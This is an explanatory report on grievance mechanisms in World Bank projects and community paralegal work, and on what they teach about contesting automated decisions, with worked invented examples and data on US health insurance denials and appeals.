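# What grievance mechanisms in development projects teach about contesting AI decisions

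## Grievance mechanisms, community paralegals and automated decisions

A grievance mechanism is a procedure through which people affected by a project or programme can complain and get an answer. Development banks, which lend governments money for projects such as roads, dams and schools, have built these procedures into their projects since the 1990s. Community paralegals, who are trained but are not lawyers, have helped people in many countries use the law and deal with officials for even longer. Both practices developed around decisions that officials made by hand, such as who owns a plot of land or who qualifies for a payment. Public agencies and companies now leave many such decisions to computer systems. Someone rejected by one of these systems is in much the same position as a farmer left off a compensation list. Both have to find out what happened, object, and reach someone who can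 change the decision.

### A complaint about land

In an invented but ordinary case, a government borrows from the World Bank to widen a road. The road agency has to pay the families whose land it takes, so its surveyors walk the route, write down whoever they find on each plot and turn their notes into a compensation list. One family is away that week for the harvest in another district. When they come home, there are marker posts in their field and their name is not on the list. A clerk at the site office tells them that the list is closed.

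The family could sue, but court cases are slow and cost money. *Gaining Traction or Spinning Wheels?*, a World Bank research paper by Pfeil and Agarwal, describes the project-level grievance mechanism as an alternative to court. The borrower, which is the ministry or public agency carrying out the work, runs the mechanism for a single project. A road agency might open a complaints desk in each district town, with a phone line and one officer responsible for replies. The agency benefits too, because its managers learn early from complaints about disputes that could delay construction.

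A World Bank guidance note on grievance redress in projects recommends a sequence of steps. The family complains in person or by phone, text message, email or letter, and staff write down any oral complaint. Staff log the complaint, give it a number and hand over a receipt with an outline of the procedure and its deadlines, which they read aloud to anyone who cannot read. The officer in charge then has a set number of days, ideally a week or less, to reply in writing. In that reply, the officer may offer a solution, invite the family to a meeting to discuss several, or pass the case to a body with the right mandate, such as a resettlement committee.

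If the two sides cannot agree, the Bank recommends offering an appeal to the national courts or, in countries where people have little faith in the courts, to a panel of senior people with some distance from the project. If they do agree, both sign a minute of what the agency will do, and a second minute once it has done it.

The World Bank's *Grievance Redress Mechanism Checklist* (2020) describes a full system, but borrowers may run a simpler one where the risks are small. The Bank uses "grievance redress mechanism" and "grievance mechanism" to mean the same thing.

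### The World Bank's three levels

In 1997 the World Bank grouped ten of its operating policies as "safeguards" against environmental and social harm. Two of them, on indigenous peoples and on involuntary resettlement, required borrowers to set up a grievance mechanism wherever those policies applied. Since 1 October 2018 the Bank has applied a new Environmental and Social Framework to all new investment projects, the loans and grants that pay for physical and social infrastructure. The last of the framework's ten standards, *ESS10 Stakeholder Engagement and Information Disclosure*, requires every such project to have a grievance mechanism. According to Pfeil and Agarwal, the mechanism has to be accessible, inclusive and "proportionate to the potential risks and impacts of the project". Bank staff have since reviewed how many of these mechanisms receive any complaints.

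The World Bank's Grievance Redress Service operates above the project level. The Bank opened it in March 2015, five years after its evaluation group had recommended something similar. Under the conditions on the World Bank's *Grievance Redress Service* page, an individual, a community or a representative with written authority can complain. The complaint must be in writing and concern a project that is in preparation, under way or closed for less than 15 months. The complainant must allege that the project has affected them or will do so, but need not provide evidence. The published conditions do not require the road family to try the road agency's desk first. The service's staff work with the Bank's project team and the community to find a solution, and they answer to the same Bank management as the project team.

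The Inspection Panel is older than the service and has a different job, which is to examine whether the Bank followed its own policies. The Bank's Board of Executive Directors created the Panel in 1993, and the Panel reports to the Board. It was the first independent accountability mechanism at any multilateral development bank, meaning a complaints body that does not report to the managers whose projects it examines. In the road case, the Panel would look at whether Bank staff had held the project to the Bank's rules on resettlement and whether any failure to do so had harmed the family, but it would not decide who owned the field.

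According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *How to File a Complaint (Request for Inspection)*, a request normally has to come from two or more people in the country of the project, or from their representative. They must already have raised the matter with Bank management and been dissatisfied with the result. They may write in any language and need not cite a policy. If the Panel registers the request, management has 21 business days to respond. The Panel then weighs both sides and recommends to the Board whether to investigate, and the Board decides.

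If the Board approves an investigation, the complainants and the borrower can first choose to negotiate through a separate office, the Dispute Resolution Service. Negotiating pauses the Panel's work for up to a year, or eighteen months if both sides agree to extend it. An investigation generally takes about six months. Management then has six weeks to propose an action plan in response to the Panel's findings, and the Board decides whether to approve it.

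The World Bank (2026) announced in June that its Boards had approved a merger of three independent bodies, the Inspection Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (which takes complaints about the Bank Group's private-sector projects). The merged body will take the generic name Independent Accountability Mechanism and report directly to the Boards. The existing bodies will keep their present rules until it opens. Choi (2026), in *World Bank taps 2nd Korean vice president*, reported that its first head, the former Asian Development Bank executive Um Woo-chong, takes office on 18 January 2027. The Grievance Redress Service, which is part of management, is not included in the merger.

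### Community paralegals

All these channels depend on somebody knowing they exist and being able to make a case. A community paralegal is a trained person, not a lawyer, who helps people in a community understand and use the law and deal with officials. Namati, an organisation whose paralegals work on land, health, citizenship and the environment, distinguishes them from law-firm paralegals, who mainly assist lawyers. Community paralegals work directly with the people who have the problem. They still keep a link to lawyers, much as village health workers do to doctors, and the prospect of a lawsuit can get a stronger party to negotiate.

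In *Paralegals in Comparative Perspective*, Maru and Gauri draw on studies from six countries to identify six methods that paralegals use. Paralegals teach people what the law provides, mediate disputes, organise groups to act together, argue cases before officials, watch for violations and, with a lawyer's help, go to court. Teachers, village elders and trade unionists do some of these things too. Maru and Gauri see paralegals as distinctive because they combine these methods and keep working towards a remedy after the teaching is done.

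Their opening example is from Mbiuni, a town in a dry part of eastern Kenya. Sand holds water, and miners from Nairobi were removing so much of it that the town's only local sources of drinking water were close to failing. Residents went to the police, the district officer and the local chief, and each claimed to have no authority over the miners. Some people then set fire to a truck. The police arrested two demonstrators, and the mining went on.

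Kenya had adopted national guidelines in 2007 that allow sand mining only at sites approved by a district committee. No committee had approved the Mbiuni site, but the residents had never seen the guidelines, and the district officer had not mentioned them. Two community paralegals explained the rules at two public meetings of about 400 people each, and then helped residents write a petition to several agencies, including the National Environmental Management Authority, which had issued the guidelines. The authority ordered the mine to close and asked the provincial administration to enforce the order. The mining stopped, though Maru and Gauri doubt the victory is secure, given how powerful Kenya's sand cartels are.

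Community paralegal work goes back at least to South Africa in the 1950s. Under apartheid, paralegals helped people of colour defend themselves against the pass laws, which restricted their movement, and publicised the conditions of people the state had forcibly moved. Some worked from African National Congress offices or the homes of community leaders, and some had the support of the organisation Black Sash. In the Philippines, the Free Legal Assistance Group began training paralegals in the 1970s, often to help people the Marcos regime accused of violating martial law. In Indonesia, two legal aid movements that worked through paralegals emerged under the repressive New Order government, one in the 1970s and the other in the 1990s.

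As those three countries moved towards democracy, paralegals went from protecting people against the state to helping them claim what it had newly promised. In South Africa, much of their work is now helping people obtain social security, pensions and health care. The practice is newer elsewhere; in Liberia it dates from 2007. Maru and Gauri list legislation that recognises community paralegals in ten countries, as well as in England and Wales and two Canadian provinces. The development organisation BRAC runs one of the largest programmes, with more than 6,000 paralegals.

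### Automated decisions and the ways to answer them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that an official makes relying on its output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) covers both forms, with examples including criminal sentencing, hiring and loan applications.

Suppose a kitchen worker applies for help with the rent. The benefits agency's program takes her earnings from payroll records. It finds a month in which her employer paid her four months of back wages at once, treats that sum as her normal monthly pay and rejects her claim because her income is too high. The program might send the rejection letter itself, or a caseworker might see "ineligible" on a screen and sign the letter. Both are automated decisions, but some legal rights of appeal cover only fully automated ones.

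Her first option is to contest the decision by arguing that it was wrong and asking for it to be changed. Here she would say that the program misread her pay. Another option is recourse, which in machine learning research means changing one's own circumstances to get a better result next time. Ustun and colleagues, in a 2019 definition reported by Lyons and colleagues, describe it as a person's ability to change a model's output by changing the facts that go into it. They also built a tool that lists changes that would reverse the result. The kitchen worker might wait until the back pay drops out of her record and apply again. That could work, but it would not undo the refusal or recover the rent she had lost in the meantime. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, whom Lyons and colleagues also cite, point out that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the original decision was correct. Lawyers use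 "recourse" to mean nearly the opposite, the righting of a wrong.

A complaint is any statement that something has gone wrong, such as a rude clerk, a late letter, dust from a building site or a refusal. The person who handles it may respond with an apology, a repair or some information. An appeal is a request for a new decision on a particular case from someone with the power to make one. Grievance mechanisms handle both, so a family can complain about a compensation list and then appeal if the complaint is rejected.

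Explanation and human review are also easy to confuse. An explanation gives the reasons for a decision but does not change it. If the kitchen worker's letter had given the reason as "monthly income: four times your usual wage", she would have known what to dispute, but she would still have had no rent money. Human review is a fresh look at an automated decision by a person. The term can refer to a reviewer who has the power to overturn the refusal or to one who can only confirm that the program ran as intended. For certain fully automated decisions, Article 22(3) of the European Union's data protection law grants separate rights to human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues similarly hold that contesting a decision requires an explanation, a route for objecting and a process for reviewing the decision.

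### The stages of a complaint

A complaint must pass through six stages to succeed, and it can fail at any of them. The sections below cover how to measure whether complaints achieve anything, then each stage in order.

1. Learning of the decision. The family sees posts in the field, and the kitchen worker opens a letter. They also need to learn the reason, and to hear that there is somewhere to complain.

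2. Filing. This is the step at which a person puts the objection to the agency, alone or with the help of a paralegal or another advocate. Uptake is the number or share of affected people who file a complaint.

3. Registration. Staff record the complaint, so that someone can track it and the complainant can ask after it. In a project's own mechanism this may be no more than a line in a spreadsheet. At the Inspection Panel, registration is already a ruling that the request falls within the Panel's mandate.

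4. Reaching the decision-maker, the person or body with the legal power and the means to change a decision or the rule behind it. The clerk at the site office is not the decision-maker if only a committee in the capital can reopen the compensation list. Nor is a call-centre worker who can read the kitchen worker's file but not alter it. In Mbiuni the police, the district officer and the chief all said they were not, and the petition succeeded once it reached an agency that could order the mine to close.

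5. Correction. A remedy is a concrete correction that the person receives, such as a payment, a restored benefit or a repair, as distinct from a reply or a promise. The reversal rate is the share of decided complaints or appeals in which the original decision was changed. A reversal can come without a remedy: the agency may add the family to the list and never pay them.

6. Change to the rule. The surveyors wrote down only the people they met, so other families who were away for the harvest are probably missing too. The Bank's 2020 checklist includes regular reports to senior managers on the causes of complaints, with recommendations for preventing repeats. A caseworker who restores the kitchen worker's benefit has put one case right, and the program will go on reading back pay as monthly income until someone rewrites it.

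## Measuring whether complaints are heard

A project can have a grievance mechanism that nobody uses. Where people do use it, staff can answer every complaint on time without changing any decisions. Reports on these mechanisms often don't distinguish between whether a mechanism exists, whether it receives complaints, whether staff close them, and whether people get a remedy.

At the invented road agency, the mechanism exists once an officer has a desk and a phone, and it receives complaints once there are entries in the register. The officer closes a complaint by giving a final answer, which can be "the list cannot be reopened", but the family has a remedy only when the money arrives. Closing is not one of the six stages of a complaint because an officer can do it at any point after registration, including just before the complaint would have reached the committee that could reopen the list.

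Closure figures can look much better than the results for complainants. Pfeil and Agarwal report that Egypt's cash-transfer programme had addressed about 1.14 million (97%) of the 1.17 million complaints received since 2015, while 37% of the complaints about disability assessments ended in a changed decision.

### The eight criteria of the UN Guiding Principles

In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Principle 31 sets out eight criteria for an effective grievance mechanism outside the courts:

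- Legitimate: the people it serves trust it, and someone answers for the fair conduct of the process.
- Accessible: those people know about it, and anyone who faces particular barriers gets help.
- Predictable: it has a clear procedure, a rough timetable for each stage, and clarity about the possible outcomes.
- Equitable: complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms.
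- Transparent: the parties hear how their case is going, and the public can see enough of the results to have confidence in it.
- Rights-compatible: outcomes and remedies accord with internationally recognised human rights.
- A source of continuous learning: the people who run it use complaints to improve it and to prevent further harm.
- Based on engagement and dialogue: the operator consults users about its design and performance, and settles grievances by talking.

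The last criterion covers only mechanisms for a single operation, such as a mine or a building site. Outside assessors have since applied the list to the development banks. *Glass Half Full* (2016) built a template from it for assessing the banks' complaint bodies. Accountability Counsel's *Effectiveness Shortcomings of Management Grievance Mechanisms* (2024) uses the same criteria to argue that mechanisms run by a bank's management fall short of independent ones.

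All eight criteria describe qualities of a procedure, and an assessor can look for signs of most of them in documents. A timetable is evidence that a mechanism is predictable, and a manual in the local language is evidence that it is accessible. The World Bank's *Grievance Mechanism Checklist* (2023) recommends written operating procedures in the local language and named staff at each level. A consultant can produce all of that before anyone complains. An assessor can learn whether people trust the mechanism, or have even heard of it, only by asking them. Principle 31 sets no numbers, such as a minimum share of affected people who should know where to complain.

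Yes-or-no questions can make a planned grievance mechanism look like a working one. In *Global Review of Grievance Redress Mechanisms in World Bank Projects*, Brown asked the same yes-or-no questions of 23 projects. For a drainage and sea-wall project in Zanzibar, the answers were that the project kept a register of complaints, notified affected people of the mechanism and acted on every grievance. Brown's longer account adds that in early 2013 the database, the contact officers and the unit that would run the mechanism were not yet in place. Construction had not started either, so the missing mechanism had not yet failed anyone.

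The Open Government Partnership's literature review *Grievance Redress Mechanisms in the Public Sector* (2022) notes that some grievance mechanisms required by law or policy seem more ornamental than functional.

### The World Bank's own counts

Brown's review covers all 463 projects, worth $44 billion, that the Bank approved in its 2011 fiscal year. The team read the project documents and found a grievance mechanism in the design of half the projects. Of those, 78% had one because the Bank's policies on resettlement or indigenous peoples required it. The count includes projects whose documents only implied a mechanism, because one of the two policies applied. A smaller sample from fiscal 2008 had put the share of projects with a mechanism at 28%, though the two figures are only roughly comparable.

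To find out what happened after approval, the team interviewed Bank staff about the 23 projects and read the files. Only seven projects had data on complaints received. That is a reason for concern, but it would be a mistake to apply the fraction to the whole portfolio, because the 23 are not a representative sample. Managers mostly put forward above-average cases, so the team added others at random, and many of the mechanisms in the random group existed only on paper. A few projects had hardly begun and had given people little to complain about. Nobody from the team visited the sites to check what staff told them.

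Pfeil and Agarwal also cite a 2014 World Bank review as finding that almost half of the mechanisms that were reportedly working either received no complaints or had no data on them. They attribute this figure to Brown's review, which Brown completed in February 2013 and the World Bank published in September 2014. But Brown's findings contain no such count, and the cited page describes a Chinese highway. The figure most likely comes from a second review that the Bank completed in 2014, and the shared date would explain the mix-up. Pfeil and Agarwal do not describe how the Bank arrived at the figure. It also combines two different problems, since a mechanism with no data may have received hundreds of complaints.

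Since 2018, the Bank staff who supervise a project have had to state in its six-monthly status report whether it has a grievance mechanism, whether the mechanism is accessible, and whether there is evidence that it is receiving and resolving complaints. The most useful count from these reports is Pfeil and Agarwal's, which dates from September 2020. They found that 69% of 1,876 active projects (about 1,290) had a mechanism, and that there was evidence that 70% of those mechanisms were receiving and processing complaints. About 900 projects, or 48% of the portfolio, therefore had evidence of a mechanism in use.

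The missing 31% are not necessarily breaches, because the Bank has required a mechanism in every new investment project only since October 2018. Bank staff, rather than complainants, answered the questions. A "yes" to the third question could mean three complaints or three thousand, and none of the questions covers whether anyone received a remedy.

Pfeil and Agarwal wanted to explain why so many mechanisms exist without being used. They drew on interviews with fifteen Bank specialists in social safeguards, held in February and March 2020. In April, 94 officials who handle grievances for implementing agencies in 24 countries answered a 23-question online survey, which the Bank also published separately as *Insights into Grievance Mechanisms* (2022). The research also included follow-up discussions with eight staff from two projects and a set of case studies. These were the right people to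 ask about budgets, laws and the attitudes of ministers, but not about how complainants fared, and neither the interviews nor the survey included any complainants.

The September 2020 count appears to be the latest that covers the whole portfolio. The Bank has had better measures available. Brown describes an optional indicator that would have let project teams report complaints received and resolved, but by early 2013 no team had chosen to use it. The Bank's 2016 corporate scorecard included the share of registered grievances about project benefits that staff had resolved, but the Bank later dropped that measure. The Bretton Woods Project's *Missing in action* (2024) criticises the newest scorecard for leaving accountability out of its 22 indicators. The criteria in the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Implementing the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework* (2025) are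 adaptive management, borrowers' capacity, results and harmonisation among donors.

### From 1,000 wrong refusals to 43 corrections

Invented figures make it easier to see how complaints are lost along the way. Suppose the agency that turned down the kitchen worker has wrongly refused 1,000 people. Of these, 60% know that they can complain, and 20% of those who know do so. Clerks register 90% of the complaints. Half of the registered complaints reach someone with the power to change the decision, and that person corrects 80% of them. Multiplying the shares gives the result:

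1,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 43.2

About 43 people get the decision they should have had, and 957 do not. The last two columns of the table show how many corrections there would be if the agency improved only one stage.

| Stage | Share who pass (invented) | People left | Corrections if the share rose by 10 points | Corrections if the share were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know of the channel | 60% | 600 | 50 | 72 |
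| File a complaint | 20% | 120 | 65 | 216 |
| Clerks register it | 90% | 108 | 48 | 48 |
| Reaches someone with power | 50% | 54 | 52 | 86 |
| That person corrects it | 80% | 43 | 49 | 54 |

Improving the filing rate would raise the final result most, because raising a share from 20% to 30% increases that result by half, while raising one from 90% to 100% increases it by only a ninth. Whatever the figures, ten extra points add most at the stage with the lowest share. Those points may cost more at some stages than at others. A poster campaign might lift awareness by ten points in a month, while persuading frightened or busy people to file could take a paralegal in every district.

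The table also assumes that the stages do not affect one another. Suppose instead that the officials with power have time for only 54 cases a year. If the agency doubled the number of people who file, those officials would still see 54 cases and correct 43, and the extra complainants would wait. The agency could avoid this by improving both stages together. If 40% file and 75% of registered complaints reach someone with power, corrections rise to about 130.

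The agency's own statistics would start with the 108 registered complaints. If staff sent a final reply to each one, the agency could truthfully report that it had closed 100% of complaints, with a reversal rate of 40% (43 of 108). Neither figure would show that 96% of the people it had wronged still had no remedy.

### When nobody complains

A nearly empty complaints register can mean that complaints are not being recorded, though officials often take an empty one as good news. Christopher Bennett, who led the Bank's work on the Hubei Yiba highway in China, was suspicious because the project had recorded fewer than 200 complaints, even though the road ran through a national park and meant resettling about 10,000 people. According to Brown, Bennett and a social development specialist surveyed the affected communities and confirmed that some complaints were not reaching the formal records.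 The Bank then paid a consultant to build a text-message and web system, but residents did not adopt it either. The Bank estimated that more than 95% of grievances went to the village authorities, who wrote them down in records that were not linked to the project's database.

So people near the highway had been complaining to somebody all along. Elsewhere, an empty register may mean that people are afraid to complain, have never heard of the mechanism, or have no complaints. A highway project in Azerbaijan, for example, had received no complaints when Brown reviewed it because the agency had not yet taken any land where people lived.

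The chance of receiving no complaints depends on how many decisions were wrong and how readily people file. In the invented agency, 12% of wrongly refused people file a complaint (60% of 20%). If people file independently of one another, the chance of no complaints after five wrong refusals would be 53% (0.88⁵). After fifty it would be about one in 600, so a manager who saw no complaints could be fairly sure that the decisions were good, provided the 12% was right. If only 1% of people file, the chance of no complaints after fifty wrong refusals rises to 61%. A manager therefore cannot tell from the register alone whether the decisions are good or people are not using the channel.

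Comparing complaint counts between areas helps reveal problems. Staff running the Pantawid cash-transfer programme in the Philippines came to treat too few complaints from a province as a sign that something was wrong there. A survey of affected people, like the one in Hubei, is more direct because it includes people who never complained. The questions should cover whether people had a problem, whether they knew where to take it, and what happened if they complained.

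### When most appeals succeed

A high reversal rate is harder to interpret. If 80% of appeals succeed, the reviewers evidently have the power to change decisions and are willing to use it. The share of all refusals that were wrong may still differ from 80%, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the agency refused.

Two more invented agencies each refuse 10,000 people. The first is wrong in 1,000 cases and the second in 5,000. At each agency, 800 of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 200 whom it refused correctly. If the reviewers get every case right, both agencies have a reversal rate of 80%, although the first was wrong in 10% of its refusals and the second in 50%.

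In general, let *e* be the share of refusals that were wrong, *w* the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *c* the share of correctly refused people who appeal. Then

reversal rate = *ew* ÷ (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

The agency knows the reversal rate and the total number of appeals, but not *w* or *c*, so it cannot solve for *e*. It can only calculate a range. The error rate is lowest if the reviewers found every error, and highest if everyone who did not appeal was wronged. For both invented agencies, with 1,000 appeals and 800 reversals each, it could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

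People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, since someone who knows the refusal was justified has little reason to appeal. But many people with good cases probably never appeal, particularly those who are ill, cannot read the letter, or assume that the computer must be right. A refusal may also be reversed even though it was correct on the evidence then available, for example because the applicant has since sent in a missing document.

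### Denials by US health insurers

Few decisions have better public data on appeals than denials by US health insurers. More than half of the members of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, get their cover through private plans known as Medicare Advantage. These plans often require doctors to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient, which is known as prior authorisation. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers reversed their decision, at least in part, in 80.7% of the appeals.

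Few people appeal and most of them win, but this pattern does not hold for other kinds of US health insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Patients in these plans appealed about 263,000 of some 85 million denied in-network claims, or about three in every thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fewer than a third of prior authorisation appeals succeeded in 2022, the latest year with figures.

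| | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The three rows describe different decisions. Prior authorisation comes before treatment, when a doctor still has a reason to push for approval, whereas the HealthCare.gov figures cover bills sent afterwards. A quarter of the reasons that HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denying claims were administrative, such as a duplicate or a missing detail, and only 5% were that the care was not medically necessary. If a clinic corrects such a bill, resubmits it and gets paid, the claim drops out of the denial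 count. The appeal figures therefore do not include mistakes corrected this way.

Even among Medicare Advantage insurers, the reversal rate ranges from 51.0% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 95.5% at Centene. Centene also denied 12.3% of requests, well above the average of 7.7%. Centene's figures could reflect careless first decisions, generous reviewers, or doctors who submit missing paperwork only on appeal. KFF suggests missing documents as a possible reason for the high overall reversal rate.

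The range calculation gives an error rate between 9% and 98% for Medicare Advantage in 2024. To narrow it, someone has to examine denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general's office at the US health department, HHS OIG (2022), drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases.

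The reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. With a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, and others had asked for documents when the file already held enough evidence to approve the request. The reversal rate among appeals was above 80% in both 2019 and 2024, so using it as the error rate would have overstated the problem about sixfold.

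But if the 13% share still held in 2024, it would mean more than 500,000 wrong denials among that year's 4.1 million. Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal that year. Some of those reversals probably followed new evidence and were not errors by the inspector general's standard, so the number of uncorrected errors would probably be higher than the difference of about 150,000. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026) reports a KFF finding that insurers denied 12 to 18% of standard prior authorisation requests in 2025, but a denial rate does not measure how many denials were mistaken.

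The Medicare Advantage data don't show how many of these denials were automated. They record the number of requests, denials, appeals and reversals, but don't separately count decisions in which a program played a part. KFF notes that insurers already process claims with proprietary automated systems that the public knows little about. People also make these mistakes. The inspector general's office also sampled 250 refusals to pay for care already given, found that 18% of the denied claims met the rules, and traced most of those errors to staff who had reviewed the claims by hand.

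Since January 2026 Medicare has been testing artificial intelligence for prior authorisation in its traditional programme. The trial, called WISeR, covers selected services in six states, including skin substitutes and some treatments for pain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported complaints from doctors and patients about red tape. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) described a retired carpenter in Washington State whose spinal injection had to pass a private vendor's AI screening. It also reported that 5,944 denials became public only because of a lawsuit. A count of denials gives neither an error rate nor a reversal rate. KFF found little public information even about the technology in use.

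## Access: knowing of the channel and being able to use it

Of the 1,000 people whom the invented benefits agency wrongly refused, 880 never filed a complaint. The agency had a complaints office and a form, and its rules allowed all of them to complain, so a channel was formally available. But a person has access to a channel only if she can use it in practice, given where she lives, what she earns, what she can read and whom she is afraid of. A shopkeeper in the district town may be able to use an office that a farmhand two valleys away cannot.

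### Not knowing

In 2003 the World Bank approved a power project in Nepal that included a 75-kilometre transmission line from Khimti to Dhalkebar. The Nepal Electricity Authority, which built the line, had a 2006 resettlement plan that provided for a grievance committee. Under the plan, anyone could complain to the committee, which was to meet regularly and include one member nominated by the affected people.

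In July 2013, 103 families in Sindhuli district asked the World Bank's Inspection Panel to investigate. They wrote that none of them had heard of the committee and that they had taken their complaints to Nepal's National Human Rights Commission and Supreme Court. The Panel's team visited a year later and could not establish where anyone was supposed to file a grievance, according to its report, *Nepal* (2015). Bank managers conceded that the authority had never formed a separate committee with local members. They blamed much of the project's trouble on the insecurity left by a Maoist insurgency, which had limited their visits. The Panel acknowledged the insecurity but still found that the lack of an accessible mechanism broke the Bank's resettlement policy. In July 2015, the World Bank announced that its Board had approved an action plan in response (World Bank 2015).

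Some people know about a channel but think it is for somebody else. Around the Vishnugad Pipalkoti dam in India, several villages took in families displaced by the project and then had to share their natural resources and public services with them. The project had a working grievance mechanism, but the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Involuntary Resettlement* (2016) recounts that the host villagers assumed it served only the officially "affected people". The Bank's policy gave host communities a right to complain too.

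Good publicity does not guarantee many complaints. In a poverty programme in Tamil Nadu, India, villages put up a colourful "problem tree" poster with the names and phone numbers of the people responsible and a deadline for a reply at each level. The last row gave the email address of the Bank's project leader in Washington. Brown reprints a Bank blog post in which the project leader reported receiving about 20 emails in two years, from a programme covering some 2,500 villages. The post presents this as evidence that people used the system. It may be, if lower-level officials had settled all the other complaints, but there could also have been few emails because most people had no email.

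Pakistan's experience after the 2010 floods was very different. The government gave cash to flooded families, advertised the appeals process on television and radio, in print and through community networks, and put a grievance counter in every programme centre. By December 2012 people had lodged about 1.09 million appeals over eligibility, according to Brown. Officials had decided about 537,000 and accepted 140,000 of those (26%). Families left out of the programme knew exactly what they were missing, which must have helped as much as the advertising.

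### Distance, cost and lost wages

An environmental unit closer to the line handled the Nepalese project's grievances from before construction began until the unit's contract ran out in 2011. Its duties then passed to the project office in Kathmandu, several hours away by car, although the authority had not finished paying compensation. The Panel's 2016 summary describes this as the grievance committee moving to the capital, but according to the Panel's earlier investigation, the committee had never existed and only the unit's duties moved. The Sindhuli families said the unit had never been active in their district, so they may have lost little when it closed.

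Pfeil and Agarwal report that outside Nepal, too, some committees meet only in the capital, because it suits their members. A villager who makes the trip may need identity papers and have to pass a security check to enter the ministry. Complainants may also have to pay fees as well as the fare. Under an electricity project in Uganda, complaints that the village committee could not settle went to a district land tribunal, and Brown notes that the complainant generally had to pay for the tribunal's travel, food and allowances.

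Invented figures show how such costs put people off. Suppose the road agency underpaid a farmhand by $100, and that he would spend $16 on fares and lost wages to pursue it. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of winning, complaining is worth $10 to him on average, and he is better off staying at home. In general, a person who thinks only about money will complain when

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success as the person sees it, *V* is the value of the remedy and *c* is the cost of complaining. An office in his own village might cut the cost to $3, and then he would complain.

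Pfeil and Agarwal describe an unnamed hydropower project in Central Asia that set up offices of this kind. A local community leader acted as the resettlement contact in each of the smallest administrative units that people had to leave, and there were also contacts in the places they moved to. Every site had a small walk-in office, open nine to five, Monday to Friday. Staff recorded every grievance and had a deadline for answering it. A labourer would still have lost part of a day's pay to go there, but would not have had to pay for travel.

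The praise comes from a Bank specialist who told Pfeil and Agarwal in an interview that it was one of the best mechanisms the specialist had seen. There are no figures on complaints or remedies to check that judgement against. The specialist also said that the quality of the work fell dramatically when the head of the project unit changed, because the successor cared less about it. Walk-in offices also need a budget and staff, which many projects don't set aside. In the 2020 survey of officials who handle grievances, 41% of projects had no dedicated budget for the mechanism and 38% had nobody assigned to coordinate it.

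### Language and literacy

Nepal has 123 languages, 78 of them spoken by its indigenous peoples. Indigenous people were a large part of the population along the Khimti line, yet the electricity authority did not publish the resettlement plan in local languages. The Panel linked this to how little the families knew about the training and farming help the plan offered. Some landowners who had accepted compensation told the Panel's team they had not understood the legal papers they signed. People who could read neither Nepali nor English said nobody had translated the papers or given them copies. Someone in that position may have signed away a claim without knowing it, and has no document to bring to a committee.

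The simplest remedy is to accept spoken complaints, as the Bank recommends. The programme in Tamil Nadu also drew its instructions as pictures for people who could not read. A transport project in Mumbai accepted only written complaints and still received about 3,700, according to Brown, but that figure leaves out anyone who gave up because they had no one to write the letter for them.

### Fear of retaliation

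Pfeil and Agarwal's interviewees said that some people don't complain because they expect punishment, especially in authoritarian countries and places affected by conflict. For these people, the calculation above must also include the expected loss from retaliation. A farmhand who rents his house from a member of the committee may find that no realistic compensation is worth the risk.

The complaint over the Rogun dam in Tajikistan shows how fear of reprisals and a formal rule can together restrict access to a grievance mechanism. Two people complained to the Inspection Panel through Rivers without Boundaries, an environmental organisation based in Kazakhstan. They said they had no suitable local representative because organisations in Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan feared reprisals for complaining (World Bank Inspection Panel, 2025). The Panel recommended an investigation, but according to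 the complainants' side, the Bank's leadership then rejected the request on the ground that only people in Tajikistan, the country receiving the money, may complain (Kun.uz, *“Rivers without Boundaries” criticizes World Bank over dismissal of Rogun concerns*, 2025).

Anonymous complaints are the usual safeguard. Of the 23 projects in Brown's review, eight accepted them, three did not, and the answers for the other 12 left this unclear. Two of the eight had never received one. Anonymity works for a tip about bribery or a dangerous building site, but the family missing from the road agency's compensation list cannot complain anonymously, because the agency has to know whom to pay.

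### Distrust of the body complained about

A person with time, money and no fear of reprisals may still expect nothing to come of a complaint. Pfeil and Agarwal's interviewees gave reasons including corruption, a belief that the agency will favour its own side, and bad past experiences. These lower *p*, the person's perceived chance of success. People who get no answer also tell their neighbours, who then expect less themselves, and in the end the mechanism may receive no complaints at all.

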